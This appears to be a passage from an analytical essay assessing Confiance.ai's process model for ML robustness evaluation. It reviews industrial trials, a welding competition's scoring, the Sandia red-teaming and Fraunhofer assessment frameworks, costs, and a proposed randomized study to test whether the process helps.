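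Air Liquide's result is the most convincing because it includes a measured improvement and the company put the software, NeuralDE, into service. But the result doesn't show that modelling the evaluation helped. NeuralDE cleans up images before a machine-learning model receives them, and a company could install it without using a process model.

CEA-List reports that its AIMOS tool was easy to use and gave reproducible results in the two trials with Renault and Airbus, and that Renault planned to integrate it into quality control. CEA-List wrote the software, so an independent user's opinion would carry more weight. Even if the tool's results are reproducible, two engineers using it might choose different limits or reach different verdicts.

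### What the welding competition adds

The welding competition partly substitutes for the confidential results because its organisers published their evaluation method. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that the combined trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions.

Some of this rise may not reflect better models. Competitors could see their scores and resubmit, so they could gradually fit their models to the test. According to the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers also rescaled most parts of the score in June 2025, partway through the competition, so that a good solution (with an error rate of about 3%) would receive about 90.

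Readers also cannot tell much about a model's robustness from a combined score of 85. Robustness has a weight of 25% in the published formula, so a model with full marks on everything else could reach 85 with only 40 out of 100 for robustness.

The competitors built models and didn't follow Confiance.ai's process, so their scores can't show whether it works. The organisers' own checks are more informative, because they are a public example of people finding and correcting faults in an evaluation. The organisers ran the scoring system on artificial solutions whose quality they already knew, including a perfect one, one with about 1% errors and one that always returned OK. They then adjusted the formulas so that perfect solutions received the highest marks and the worst ones the lowest. They also noticed that defective welds made up too much of the test set for gradual change, which biased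 the score, so they extended that set.

### Upkeep and use of the Body of Knowledge

Confiance.ai opened the Body of Knowledge, its website of process models and guidelines, in March 2024, but the programme was due to finish at the end of that year. Without an owner, such a site would soon be out of date, for example if a new standard changed the rules for setting thresholds.

The European Trustworthy AI Association, founded in Brussels in September 2025, has taken over the programme's results, by its own count more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools. During a preparatory year, its founders made about 30 open-source product releases in four quarterly rounds, and more than 30 organisations joined. *European Trustworthy AI Association*, a profile on the events site b2match, describes the updates as continuous.

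The releases are good evidence that someone is maintaining the tools, but weaker evidence about the robustness process, because the association doesn't state how many releases changed a guideline or a process model. Some of the tools are also at an early stage. For example, IRT SystemX puts TADkit, which finds anomalies in measurements over time, at technology readiness level 3 of 9 (experimental proof of concept).

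The association's summary reports that companies have applied the resources to over a dozen industrial cases. It doesn't include how many projects followed the robustness process from requirement to report, or what their engineers asked to change. That information would be more useful than membership, which doesn't measure use because a laboratory might join to meet industrial partners.

There are some signs of wider influence. Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* describes how AI4CCAM, a European project on automated driving, draws on Confiance.ai's list of trust properties. The project has adopted some of Confiance.ai's vocabulary, which is a smaller commitment than adopting its evaluation process. AI4CCAM planned to apply its method first to a driver-assistance system that deals with trajectories.

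Renault engineer Antoine Leblanc explains in IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* why a company might want a shared method. He complains that existing commercial solutions depend on short-lived services and are often far removed from what people in the factory know. This is a reasonable motive for supporting the programme, but he describes its aims, not what Renault gained from it.

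### Cases that outsiders can examine

The closest public counterpart to a Confiance.ai trial is *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System* (2022), in which Wozniak, Segura and colleagues altered images with common perturbations and realistic transformations, then compared an industrial system with reference models. They found possible improvements to both the system and the metrics they had used to judge it. A team that follows a fixed process should expect the same, and needs a way to correct the test as well as the model.

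CFTL's *Retour d'expérience sur le test de la robustesse d'un système industriel* (2023), a presentation to French software testers about the same work, lists some general difficulties. One is the oracle problem: testers may have no reliable way to determine the right answer. For example, if artificial fog hides a pedestrian 80 metres away, they have to decide whether the detector should still find her. A process model can make a system engineer responsible for that decision, but the engineer still has to work out the answer. The presentation also notes that testers need knowledge of the application and that they lack coverage metrics. In conventional software, they can count the lines of code that their tests have run, but road scenes have no comparable measure.

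SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that researchers in Sweden built by following AMLAS. They developed and tested it in a simulator, and published its code and safety case. An outsider can therefore trace a requirement to the data, the test and the argument, which isn't possible for the Renault trial. However, tests in a simulator don't show how the detector would perform on real roads. No similar team has built a version of SMIRK without AMLAS either, so nobody can tell how much the method contributed.

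The MLEAP project of EASA, the European aviation authority, studied methods for assessing data, generalisation and robustness, with examples such as speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft. Applicants can use this work to choose methods, but it doesn't test whether following a process model helps teams judge a machine learning model better.

### The Sandia process

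Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research organisation, bases its approach on red teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, sets out eight steps. The team defines the scope, recruits specialists, gathers information, finds where someone could affect the model, plans its tests, runs them, analyses the impact on the whole system, and writes a report.

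This process covers failures that a perturbation test would miss. For example, someone might edit a configuration file so that the weld model returns OK at a lower confidence. Testing a separate copy of the model on dimmed photographs would not reveal the change, but the Sandia team would check the file as part of the surrounding infrastructure.

Smith and colleagues also rank the information that an assessment needs. The table gives some of their ratings.

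| Item | For assessing performance | For assessing attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Critical | Critical |
| Source code of the ML model | Critical | High |
| Trained model | High | Critical |
| Documentation | Medium | Medium |

"Critical" means the team can't do that part of the assessment satisfactorily without the item. "High" means the team needs it but can find another way, usually at extra cost. If a supplier withholds the trained model, for example, the team could train a similar one from the data and code. That might give a fair idea of performance, but an attack that works on the substitute might not work on the original.

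Confiance.ai could usefully add such ratings to its exchange items, which show what an activity needs but not whether the work must stop without it. Smith and colleagues also require the final report to list anything the team couldn't assess and the resulting risk. This would prevent a supplier from improving its result by withholding information.

Their scoring rubric is less convincing. It rates four areas as high, medium or low risk, and "model trust" can reach medium risk if defences against attacks are in place, whether or not they work. A team could get a better rating for gradient masking, which may only make harmful changes harder to find. The attack tests might expose the problem, but the rating should depend on their results.

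The rubric also sets no threshold for "robust enough" and leaves the assessors to decide whether a component qualifies. Smith and colleagues offer the eight-step process as a starting point and don't report applying it to a system, so the paper provides no evidence that it leads to better evaluations.

### The Fraunhofer framework

*Towards an Evaluation Methodology of ML Systems from the Perspective of Robustness* (Gala, Schneider and Vogt, 2024) proposes a framework that developers and certification authorities can use to assess several properties of a system. The paper demonstrates the framework on robustness and data quality, using OpenSky, a collection of signals from aircraft in flight. The model is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences.

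They test robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change δ to an input x that makes the model give a wrong answer. In a common form, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ),

where g is positive while the model's answer is still right and zero once it is wrong. The number c sets how much the attack favours a wrong answer over a small change. If c is too low, the attack may leave the answer unchanged, and if it is too high, it may find a much larger change than necessary.

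This formula needs more care when applied to flight data. Suppose the input gives an aircraft's position once a second. Moving one position by 500 metres may look small on a map, but the aircraft would have to gain and then lose about 1,800 kilometres an hour to follow the altered track. An attack that allows such changes could cause a failure that no real flight would, although a faulty or false signal might. The engineers therefore have to decide whether to test against unusual flights or corrupted signals.

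Gala and colleagues assess data quality by using outlier detection to check whether the data are consistent. Assessing data quality together with robustness makes sense because a corrupted position in the test data could otherwise look like a weakness in the model. They describe the work as an initial step. Testing one attack on one model shows that engineers can apply the framework, but not that it improves their assessments.

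### Benefits and costs

The strongest argument for a process model is traceability, a benefit that can be shown without an experiment. But traceability depends on someone keeping the recorded links correct, since a missing link can lead the team to trust an old result that no longer applies.

Repeatability is harder to establish, because Confiance.ai's process lets engineers set some limits by judgement. A shared language plausibly helps, given the confusion over words such as "validation", but none of the trials reports whether system engineers understood the results better.

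The time needed is easier to estimate. If two people each spend half a day a year reviewing each of the association's 130 guidelines, the reviews take 130 person-days a year, more than half a working year for one person. Split among 30 members, that is just over 4 days each. Sharing the upkeep is therefore sensible, provided the members can use the same guidelines without much adaptation.

A detailed process also fits poorly with how developers train models. They may try 20 versions in a week and keep one. If they had to complete full records for every version, they would probably fill them in afterwards or avoid the process. A better rule would be to log the data and settings automatically for all 20, and apply the full process only to the version they want to release.

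Templates written for older systems can add to the paperwork. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) finds that AMDiRE, a set of requirements templates, promotes consistency and traceability but mainly suits deterministic systems, which always respond to the same conditions in the same specified way. For a weld model, a template must also cover error rates, confidence levels and the data behind them. As a direction for research, the paper proposes combining AMDiRE with PerSpecML, which offers guidance on data-driven behaviour.

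Form-filling becomes a safety problem when engineers stop thinking once the form is complete. An engineer who has entered "luminosity" as the perturbation type may stop looking for other ways the light could change, such as reflections from a new steel. A factory with one model and a small team would probably get most of the benefit from a short checklist with a tolerance, a record of the data and an independent final test. A full process model makes more sense for a company with many models, several teams and frequent changes.

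### A study that could settle the question

To test these claims, researchers could randomly assign several teams to three groups and have them all evaluate the same weld model. One group would receive the Confiance.ai process model, one a single-page checklist, and one neither. All the teams would have the same tools, photographs, time and amount of training. Without the checklist group, a good result for the process model might only show that any written reminder helps.

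The researchers would plant faults in the material, as in these examples.

| Planted fault | How a team could find it | Does the Confiance.ai process prompt the team to look? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The requirement has no tolerance at 60 lumens | Compare the required light levels with the stated limits | Yes, as a condition for starting |
| One tool can't produce 40% dimming | Check its settings | Yes, when selecting a tool |
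| The model file is an old version | Compare its identifier with the one in the requirement | Partly, when gathering the inputs |
| The developers trained the model on 100 of the test welds | Search both datasets for the same welds | No |
| The software leaves UNKNOWN answers out of the score | Compare the number of answers with the number of photographs | No |

Someone outside Confiance.ai should choose the faults, because its own engineers might pick ones their process is good at finding. The scorers should also count false alarms. Otherwise, a team could do well by objecting to everything.

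The teams would then decide whether the model meets its requirement. A simple measure of agreement is the share of pairs of teams that reach the same verdict. If k of n teams pass the model and the rest fail it, the agreement is

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

If 9 of 12 teams pass the model and 3 fail it, 59% of pairs of teams agree. But all 12 could agree and be wrong, for example if the process led them to the same unsuitable dimming tool. The researchers therefore need to know the right verdict. They could build several models with different weaknesses and test each one beforehand on a much larger set of photographs that the teams never see.

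The study would need quite a few teams. Suppose the researchers plant ten faults and want to detect an average improvement of two, and the number that teams find has a standard deviation of two. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 2² ≈ 16

teams in each group, or 48 in total. They could reduce this by first asking every team to evaluate a different model without help. If the two results had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would roughly halve the number of teams needed. With two engineers per team and two days per evaluation, 24 teams would take 192 person-days.

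If the process group found more missing tolerances and wrong versions but not more reused photographs, Confiance.ai would know which activities to add. If the checklist group did just as well, a factory could avoid the cost of the larger model.
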